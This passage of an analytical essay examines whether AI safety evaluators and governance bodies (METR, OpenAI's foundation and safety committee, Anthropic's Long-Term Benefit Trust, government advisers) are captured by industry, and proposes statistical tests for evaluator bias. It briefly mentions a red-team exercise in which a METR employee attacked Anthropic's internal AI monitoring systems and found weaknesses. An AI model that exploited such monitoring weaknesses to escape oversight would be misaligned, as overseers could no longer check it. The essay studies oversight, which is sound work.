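The November finding was more awkward for Anthropic because it compared the company's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97,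 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. When METR published the review, its staff were working in Anthropic's offices under an arrangement that Anthropic could end. The review also followed a study whose team included someone who was discussing a job at Anthropic.

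METR's separate estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR settled on about two and warned that this figure was highly uncertain. Here too, an evaluator looking for a way to support Anthropic's August wording could have stressed the 1.4.

To see how much such a finding should change an observer's mind, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that METR is independent, a 40 per cent chance that it is weakly captured and a 10 per cent chance that it is strongly captured. Suppose also that an independent evaluator would publish a finding like November's 60 per cent of the time, a weakly captured one 40 per cent of the time and a strongly captured one 5 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the result is instructive:

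| METR's condition | Before the finding | After the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 50% | 65% |
| Weakly captured | 40% | 34% |
| Strongly captured | 10% | 1% |

The finding nearly rules out the possibility that the evaluator exists only to reassure the public. It provides much less evidence against weak capture, because a mildly sympathetic evaluator would also notice a gap between two versions of the same report. The figure of 1.97 came from a calculation, which leaves little room for sympathy to affect it.

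Sympathy could more easily influence the judgement that catastrophic risk was low, and METR agreed with Anthropic on that judgement both times. In May, METR gave two reasons that didn't depend on Anthropic's survey. Its own tests had found that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of those fields. Readers can check the second reason and some of the first. The redactions in November leave outsiders with less information to check.

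Evaluators may also publish criticism partly to answer their own critics. By November METR had faced two months of public accusations that it was too close to Anthropic, and a critical review was a good way to rebut them. Nothing suggests that METR chose its conclusion for that reason, and the 1.97 would be correct whatever the motive. But if outside pressure can push an evaluator towards criticism in a prominent review, its less prominent judgements may better reflect its usual attitude.

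An AI company may welcome some findings that look adverse to it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise. In October METR reported similar results from an exercise at OpenAI, which someone from Redwood Research had helped with. Companies that ask outsiders to look for weaknesses generally want to hear about them, so reporting them takes skill but not much independence. METR would need more independence to conclude that Anthropic should delay a profitable model, and it has not yet published such a conclusion.

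## Company directors, trustees and government advisers

An outside evaluator can recommend that an AI company delay a model, but only the company's directors, or officials with legal powers, can require it to. These overseers have more power than METR and often have closer ties to AI companies. Some own shares in the companies or used to work for them, and a few have gone from overseeing a company to managing it.

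### Who can overrule management

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Each also has a separate body that is supposed to defend the public purpose. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the autumn of 2026, these bodies could restrain management:

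| Body | Who chooses its members | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation board (11 members) | Its existing members | Appoints and removes the company's directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Can stop the release of a model |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (4 trustees, 1 vacancy) | Its existing trustees | Elects and removes a majority of the company's directors |
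| Anthropic's board (7 seats) | The trust elects the majority, and the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes for the rest | Can dismiss the chief executive |

In principle, the OpenAI Foundation could dismiss company directors who put profit ahead of safety. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so those nine would have to dismiss themselves. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director without a seat on the company's board within a year. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 came about six weeks before the deadline. The previous recruits, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, came from banking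 and joined in July, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

The safety committee has the most direct power over a dangerous model. Under the agreement with California, it can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter and Christiano serve on the committee, and neither has a company director's duties to OpenAI's shareholders.

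Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and later led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Despite these ties, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard by which his own presence on the board should offer little reassurance.

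The shares held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no economic value, and the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". When Anthropic (2026) appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) lists the other trustees as Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

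A power to elect directors matters only if the trust uses it. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the rules before Anthropic's stock market listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three.

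Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the details. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October 2026 stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The trustees could therefore resist outside investors more easily than they could resist the people who run the company.

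### What counts as an independent director

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its directors must now meet Nasdaq's rules to be called independent. A director does not qualify if, in the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it within twelve months, apart from board fees. The same applies if a close relative, or someone who shares their home, was one of its executives during those three years.

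Another limit applies to directors who run a company that does business with Anthropic. They fail the test if payments in either direction exceed 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue for the year or $200,000, whichever is more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, 5 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $3.4 billion, so the head of a company that paid Anthropic $3 billion a year could pass.

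Nasdaq's list doesn't include friendship, but the board must also decide whether a director has any other relationship that would interfere with independent judgement, and a close friendship could count. The director's own colleagues make that decision, and they may have the same friends. The board is therefore assessing itself, and the research on self-assessment by individuals gives little reason to trust the result.

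The rules can miss even close personal ties that have been disclosed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano. Even if Nasdaq's rules had applied to OpenAI, those ties would not have triggered the fixed tests, which cover relatives and housemates who are executives.

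Listing rules also address a different conflict from the one that worries people about AI, because they protect shareholders from managers who might overpay themselves or hide bad results. A director who owns many shares is useful for that purpose, and Nasdaq does not treat share ownership as disqualifying. But a large shareholding is a conflict of interest when a director must decide whether to delay a profitable model for the public's sake. Anthropic's ban on equity for trustees deals with this conflict better than Nasdaq's definition of independence does, but it doesn't extend to the directors whom the trustees elect.

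Anthropic is exempt from some Nasdaq requirements because the trust's power to elect a majority of the board makes the company a "controlled company". KSL's Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* says Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee responsible for nominations and governance. The safety and risk committee consists of Liddell and Narasimhan, both chosen by the trust. Hastings is the lead independent director.

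Neither the listing rules nor the ban on equity covers the hope of a future job. In August 2026 Anthropic named one of its trustees, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. In 2025 one of OpenAI's directors, Fidji Simo, had become a senior executive there. No public evidence suggests that either of them was lenient with management beforehand. But a trustee without shares can still hope for a well-paid job, and the other trustees now know that such jobs are available.

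### Friends on the board

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), the economists Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tested whether friendship makes directors more lenient. They studied the boards of the hundred largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. They couldn't observe friendships, so they looked for things a director and the chief executive had in common, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of these.

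87 per cent of the boards were independent by the usual definition. When Hwang and Kim also required social independence, the figure fell to 62 per cent. Boards that met both standards paid chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly.

Two people who studied engineering in Texas may never have met, so the measure must have labelled some strangers as friends. Such errors usually make a real difference harder to detect, so it is more impressive that Hwang and Kim found one. However, companies do not choose their directors at random. A powerful chief executive might get both high pay and a board of people with similar backgrounds, even if those backgrounds had no effect on the directors' judgement.

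*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by the economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, uses a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Boards with a larger share of these "co-opted" directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, and they paid their chief executives more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office predicted these outcomes better than the usual count of independent directors.

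Anthropic scores the maximum on this measure, because Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding and every director joined during his tenure. Any company still run by its founder would score the same, so the score can't show whether Anthropic's board is unusually compliant. The measure matters because chief executives normally influence who joins the board. The trust is meant to remove that influence, and whether it does depends on how the trustees find candidates and how much management's opinion counts.

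The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira defended friendly boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), arguing that chief executives will tell directors less if the directors are likely to use the information against them. A board of strangers might therefore judge more fairly but know less. This is a serious problem at an AI company, where directors depend on staff to explain what a new model can do.

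### A court judges independence from outside

In 2003 a Delaware court had to decide whether two directors of the software company Oracle were independent enough to investigate their colleagues. Shareholders had accused the chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three others of selling shares when they knew bad results were coming. Oracle set up a special committee of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales. They investigated at length and recommended that the court dismiss the case.

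Neither professor had a financial tie to the accused that ordinary rules would have covered. But one of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators. Another was a Stanford graduate who gave generously to the university, and Ellison had donated to it and discussed giving much more. The judge, Leo Strine, refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the committee had failed to prove its independence, reasoning that people care about more than money. He did not find that the professors were biased or dishonest.

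Strine looked at facts about the university that anyone could check and asked how hard it would be for someone in the professors' position to accuse these particular people. He did not have to know what the professors were thinking or rely on their assurances. A court could ask the same question about a trustee who belongs to the same small community as a company's founders.

The case went ahead, and in 2004 Strine ruled for the remaining defendants because the evidence against them was too weak. The committee had probably reached the right conclusion, but that doesn't make the 2003 ruling a mistake. Shareholders had no good reason to trust the committee's word until someone less connected had examined the evidence.

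The burden of proof mattered a great deal in the Oracle case. The committee had to prove that it was independent, whereas shareholders who sue usually have to show that the directors are not. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, Delaware's Supreme Court held that shared social circles and a business friendship were not enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. In 2025 Delaware made such challenges harder in many cases involving conflicts of interest. Courts now strongly presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's definition of independence. Anthropic and OpenAI's company are both Delaware corporations, so a friendship that Nasdaq's fixed tests ignore may also be difficult to raise in court.

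### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders without shares in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever changed his mind, Altman returned, and only D'Angelo, of the four, stayed on the board.

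It is hard to call those directors captured by management, because they used their strongest power against a popular chief executive when a share sale that would have made many employees rich was at stake. That is better evidence of independence than anything they could have said about themselves, though it doesn't show that their judgement was sound. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and was within the board's discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

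Some critics blamed Altman's dismissal on effective altruism, a movement Toner and McCauley had links to. If those links made the two directors too suspicious of Altman, they had lost some independence, but capture would have made them too trusting. The board's poor access to information is a simpler explanation for much of the distrust. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

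The directors who acted bore the consequences. Anyone who joins such a board now knows that staff and investors may reverse a dismissal within a week, and that the directors behind it may lose their seats. A board that has never overruled its chief executive might be satisfied with the company, captured by it or afraid that an attempt would fail, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

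If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing correctly, the trustees there face a similar danger. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back, while Anthropic's employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters, and they could join the founders in formally overruling the trust. This might protect the company from a foolish board, but it would also protect the founders from a wise one if the staff were loyal to them or worried about the value of their shares.

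### Studies of influence over AI policy

Government officials often depend on AI companies for information, though they do not owe the companies their positions. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which questions officials consider), 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through status.

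These numbers reflect what came to mind for experts in the interviews and don't measure how often each kind of influence succeeded. Seven mentions could understate cultural capture, because an official who defers to a famous researcher may not notice doing so, while lobbyists leave records. Or the experts could have been guessing about other people's motives. The study also predates the second Trump administration, which has been much more openly sympathetic to the industry's wish for light regulation. The experts worried most about rules that were missing, weak or too narrowly focused.

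Birhane and colleagues counted 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles, and these cover a wider range of conduct. They include bribery and officials owning shares, but also companies hyping their products and complaining that rules are unfair. The two most common categories were attempts to shape research and public debate, and evasion of the law, which includes ignoring laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. A company can ignore copyright law, for example, without changing any overseer's judgement.

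The results depended heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They found lobbying in 10 of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that they and other experts had built up while discussing capture, but in only two of the other 75, which came from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in six of the 25 articles and four of the 75. Lobbying must have been going on throughout those summits, so its near-absence from the Reuters articles probably reflects what journalists consider news.

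The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, which would have removed careless mistakes. But the researchers all belonged to the team that had designed the list, and discussion wouldn't have corrected any shared tendency to see capture. They found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

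Some of the individual cases are still useful because readers can check their facts without accepting the rest of the list. In four of the ten revolving-door cases, for example, officials in the United States or Britain owned part of a company in the industry while in office.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one kind of capture, information capture, more directly by analysing 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. The theory of information capture predicts that companies' comments would contain the most evidence, because it holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

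This is good evidence that public comments alone do not give companies control of the facts. However, counting citations can't reveal influence through private meetings or show which comments officials believed. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that businesses had disproportionate influence on the final versions of other American rules, but they also note that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture.

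### Officials with shares in AI companies

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their financial interests, or those of a spouse or any organisation with which they are negotiating a job. The ban is stricter than the form METR used, which didn't ask about job negotiations. However, the government can waive the ban in advance if it decides that an interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

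David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and received ethics waivers for both subjects. He sold some of his holdings, but in November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments and linked 449 of them to AI. His public filings listed most of the 449 as software or hardware companies, even though they advertised AI products. Sacks and his representatives said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

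A waiver is better than self-assessment in that a government lawyer makes the decision and writes down the reasons. But the lawyer works for the administration that wants to employ the official. The test is also questionable when it compares the holding with the official's total wealth. Someone who has $200 million and keeps 1 per cent of it in AI companies still has $2 million that depends on how those companies do. The doctors who changed their prescribing after a $20 meal presumably didn't need the meal, so the research doesn't support the idea that small ties are harmless to rich people.

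It is harder to say that the shares changed Sacks's advice. He was enthusiastic about technology before he entered government, and an investor who believes in AI will both buy AI shares and oppose strict rules. He might have given the same advice without owning any. As with the economists on company boards, the administration could have got advice favourable to the industry just by choosing someone who already held those views.

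### Government institutes and policy fellowships

The government institutes that test AI models need people who have built such models, so they recruit from AI companies, and they also lose staff to them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. The research on bank regulators and SEC lawyers did not find that people who moved to industry were generally more lenient beforehand, so these moves alone are weak evidence of capture. Unlike law enforcement agencies, though, the AI institutes have mostly relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, which gives them the same reason as outside evaluators to be agreeable.

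Fellowships bring technical staff into government offices that couldn't otherwise afford them. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

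The second arrangement creates the clearer conflict of interest, because the donors included companies that the Senate was considering regulating. In both cases the money passed through an intermediary and the fellows reported to the offices that hosted them, so donors could not simply give them orders. Donors can have more influence through the choice of fellows. A programme that selects people who worry about AI catastrophes will fill offices with sincere advocates of that view, who would truthfully say that nobody had told them what to think.

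Whether this favours the companies depends on the policy. Fellows who fear a catastrophe may support licences and mandatory tests that AI companies dislike. Critics say such rules would burden small competitors more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Knowing who funds the fellows doesn't settle this disagreement, because people with no connection to Moskovitz or the companies are on both sides.

### The shortage of independent experts

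Officials defend their reliance on industry by saying that hardly anyone else understands the technology. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists safety tasks for which only the developer of an advanced model could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and watching for illicit use. Officials who write rules for such work without consulting anyone who has done it will probably write bad ones. Ball later helped write AI policy at the White House. Dickinson acknowledges that officials need industry expertise, but warns that the companies supplying it have an interest in the result.

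Universities have fewer independent advisers to offer than one might hope. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study which found that 88 per cent of AI faculty at several prestigious universities had at some time worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. The figure includes old research grants as well as current salaries, without distinguishing between them, so it exaggerates the problem. But it shows that a government that excluded everyone with any past tie to these companies would have very few academics left to ask.

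The shortage of experts is a good reason to hire people who used to work at AI companies. It is a much weaker reason to let them keep their shares, because they would still have their expertise after selling. They can also stop taking consulting fees and discussing future jobs with the companies. The shortage is a better reason to accept friendships and a shared outlook, which people can't give up on request and which usually come with the experience that makes them useful.

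Anthropic's trust has moved away from such people. Its first five members included Christiano and the interim head of Effective Ventures, an organisation central to effective altruism. Of those five, only Shah remains, and the newest members are a central banker and a physicist. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The newcomers probably have fewer friends in the industry, which should make it easier for them to say no to Anthropic, but they will also depend more on its staff to tell them when they need to.

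## Measurements that could reveal capture

An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might rate one of its models as low risk because of those friendships or because the model is safe. Asking the evaluator doesn't help much, so an outsider has to look at the ratings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on bias in AI evaluators' judgements and for tracking how well evaluators perform. Both are difficult because nobody knows what the correct rating would have been.

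### Comparing judges who see the same evidence

Suppose several judges score how dangerous a model is, from 0 to 100. A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = true risk + b (only if the judge has a tie to the company) + noise

Here b is the bias that comes with the tie, and it is negative if ties make judges lenient. Noise is the random variation between careful readings. The true risk is unknown, but it is the same for everyone who assesses the same AI model. If we subtract the score of a judge without a tie from the score of a judge with one, the true risk cancels and leaves b plus some noise. Averaging over many AI models reduces the noise.

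In this invented example, b is −6:

| AI model | True risk (unknown to everyone) | Judge without a tie | Judge with a tie | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 43 | 35 | −8 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 51 | −7 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 65 | −6 |

The average difference is −7, which is close to −6, and the calculation never uses the true risks.

Having both judges assess the same models also requires far less data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, about 11 models give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point bias, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If each judge saw different models, whose true risks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the same test would need about 110 models in each group. Even that many models wouldn't help if the companies with the safest models were also the ones that invited their friends to evaluate them.

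The psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) used almost this design in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and led each to believe either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. The gap was larger on an instrument that required more subjective judgement than on one based mostly on facts such as age and criminal record.

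Murrie and colleagues assigned each expert to a side, so the gap can't be due to opinions the experts already held. When evaluators have real ties to a company, b would reflect both changes in their judgement and the company's choice of evaluators who already trust it. Comparing the same evaluator's scores before and after the tie began would help to separate these two effects.

The judge without a tie to the company may also be biased. Suppose this judge dislikes the company and scores its models 4 points too high, while the judge with a tie scores them 6 points too low. The tied judge's scores are then 10 points lower, but the scores alone don't show how much of that difference comes from each judge's bias.

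### When every judge has the same tie

A bias that all the judges share cancels out when one judge's score is subtracted from another's, just as the true risk does. Suppose everyone qualified to assess AI models belongs to one community, which underestimates the models' danger by 20 points. The official evaluator and the supposedly independent reviewer will both give a score of about 30 to a model with a true risk of 50. The average difference between their scores will be zero however many models they assess, and would still be zero if the shared bias were 40 points.

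If reviewers share part of the evaluators' bias, comparing their scores won't reveal that part. If evaluators with close ties to a company score it 20 points too low, and the reviewers score it 10 points too low because they have some of the same friends, the measured bias is only 10 points.

Capture in AI oversight is hard to measure mainly because there are so few qualified judges. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised outside auditors were few and all based in the United States or Britain. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that a small number of organisations produce most of the serious tests for comparing advanced AI systems, and that most of these organisations are linked by employment, funding or access to the systems they evaluate. A culture shared by overseers and outside judges might make both groups too lenient or too alarmed,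 and comparing their judgments would not reveal either bias.

One remedy is to recruit judges from further away, such as nuclear inspectors, drug-safety statisticians or computer scientists in countries without a leading AI company. Cotra argues that outside scientists bring a fresh perspective and have different incentives, since they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. But people who know less about AI will produce noisier scores, and a gap between their scores and those of the usual evaluators might reflect inexperience rather than capture.

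Using AI systems as judges would not avoid the problem, because the companies under review make the most capable ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) also found that language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves.

### Counting adverse findings

The easiest thing to count is how often an evaluator publishes an adverse finding. If evaluators with ties to a company do so in 30 per cent of their reports and evaluators without ties do so in 50 per cent, the ties may be making a difference. The number of reports each group needs depends on how far apart the two rates, p₁ and p₂, are. With p for their average, the standard formula is:

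n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. For rates of 30 and 50 per cent, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs 93 reports. Smaller differences need far more:

| Rate with ties | Rate without ties | Reports needed in each group |
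| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 40% | 50% | 388 |
| 45% | 50% | 1,565 |

Strong capture might therefore be detectable with a few dozen reports, while weak capture could need thousands.

Whether there are enough outside evaluations for two groups of 93 depends on which count is used. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, which appears to be more than enough. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish alongside their models. Companies carried out 68 per cent of these themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. That is fewer than the 186 needed, even if exactly half of them came from evaluators with ties.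 METR's fifteen reports on models are far too few for this test.

The 449 reports that the Belfer Center found also provide less information than 449 independent reports would, because reports by the same organisation tend to resemble each other. If each evaluator has written ten reports, and the results of any two of those ten have a correlation of 0.1, the number of reports required in each group rises by a factor of 1.9, from 93 to about 177. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to about 344, or 688 across both groups, which is more than the 449 found.

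More frequent evaluations would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At that rate, one evaluator at one company would need about 23 years to produce 93 reports. If five companies each hosted four evaluators, the evaluators would produce 80 reports a year and complete two groups of 93 in a little over two years. This estimate ignores the correlation between reports.

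A safer model or an easier topic can also produce a low rate of adverse findings without capture. A high rate may only mean that the company asked evaluators to look for weaknesses. The Belfer Center classified 211 of 1,120 findings as adverse, but its definition covers empirical findings about possible safety hazards, including some that a company might welcome.

An evaluator who knows that its published criticisms are being counted can add a few harmless ones to each report. These may be easy to find, since companies seldom respond visibly even to serious criticisms. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the Belfer Center's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response. Some companies may have responded privately, but if a finding leads to no change, a count of published criticisms overstates the courage it took to publish it.

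Companies can raise their published scores without influencing anyone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a company's published score can rise but never fall, as happens when companies report only their best result. If a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will on average be about 8 points too high, even if an honest evaluator runs all ten tests.

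### Second opinions from people who do not know the first

Blind re-assessment applies the simple model. Someone judges the same evidence again without knowing the first result or, where possible, which company is involved. The back-checks in the Gujarat pollution trial used a similar principle.

Physicians have used this method on X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. In *Comparison of "B" readers' interpretations of chest radiographs for asbestos related changes*, Gitlin and colleagues (2004) gave 492 X-rays to six independent readers who did not know where the X-rays came from. The doctors the claimants' lawyers had used reported signs of lung damage in 95.9 per cent of the X-rays, while the independent readers reported them in 4.5 per cent. Ordinary disagreement between careful readers can't plausibly explain so large a gap. But lawyers can choose doctors who tend to see damage, so the gap doesn't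 show that working for the claimants changed any doctor's judgement.

An experiment at a web search conference was closer to AI evaluation. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), four people reviewed each of 500 submitted papers, but only two of them could see the authors' names. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Their odds of recommending a paper from a top company were about 2.1 times as high as the quality scores from the anonymous reviews would predict.

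Adverse findings may be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a study of AI systems that read chest X-rays, shows one solution. Breathing tubes were in the wrong position in only 0.8 per cent of cases, so the researchers included all ten of these cases among the 377 X-rays that two radiologists re-read. Each radiologist saw the X-rays in a different random order, without knowing the official answers, the AI systems' answers or the other's readings. A re-assessment of AI safety reports could likewise include every borderline case and a random selection of the rest.

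In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of an advanced proprietary AI model. "Double-blind" here meant that cryptography hid the evaluators' questions from Google and the workings of Google's model from the evaluators (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Hiding the questions stops a company from training on the test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither Google nor OpenMined mentions hiding the company's identity from the evaluators, so the pilot did not test whether they favoured Google.

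A company's identity is easier to hide when evaluators are judging a model's answers. VentureBeat describes a benchmark by the research company Prolific that uses blind testing to compare AI models on qualities ordinary users care about. A safety report is much harder to disguise because it describes internal tools, policies and past incidents that specialists would recognise. An evaluator who guesses the company correctly is no longer blind, so researchers should ask evaluators to guess the company at the end and separately analyse the judgments of those who get it right.

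An organisation that controls a re-assessment can game it by choosing assessors who share its outlook, or by giving them only a summary that already contains the first evaluator's interpretation.

### Swapping the company's name

When researchers can't hide a company's identity from evaluators, they can vary its name. They write two versions of a case that differ only in the company's name, randomly assign each evaluator one version, and compare the verdicts.

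Huber and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher. They sent reviewers the same paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. About 65 per cent recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48 per cent when they saw no name and 23 per cent when they saw Smith's. This is strong evidence for the status channel that Kwak describes.

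Some of that deference may be sensible. A reviewer who can't check the data might reasonably trust a researcher with a long record of careful work, and an evaluator might have good reason to believe or doubt Anthropic when a report is unclear. The researchers could include the company's record in the file under both names, so that any remaining gap would be hard to attribute to that record.

With the same noise as before, detecting a 6-point bias would take 11 evaluators reading each version, while detecting a 2-point bias would take 98 for each. A test of METR's 25 technical staff could therefore detect only a fairly large bias. The staff might also recognise the test and judge more carefully than usual. An organisation could make this less likely by mixing test cases into ordinary work, provided that staff had agreed in advance to occasional tests and nobody acted on the verdicts from test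 cases.

Like the exercise of imagining a rival company, a name-swap test can't detect a bias towards the whole industry.

### Scoring forecasts against events

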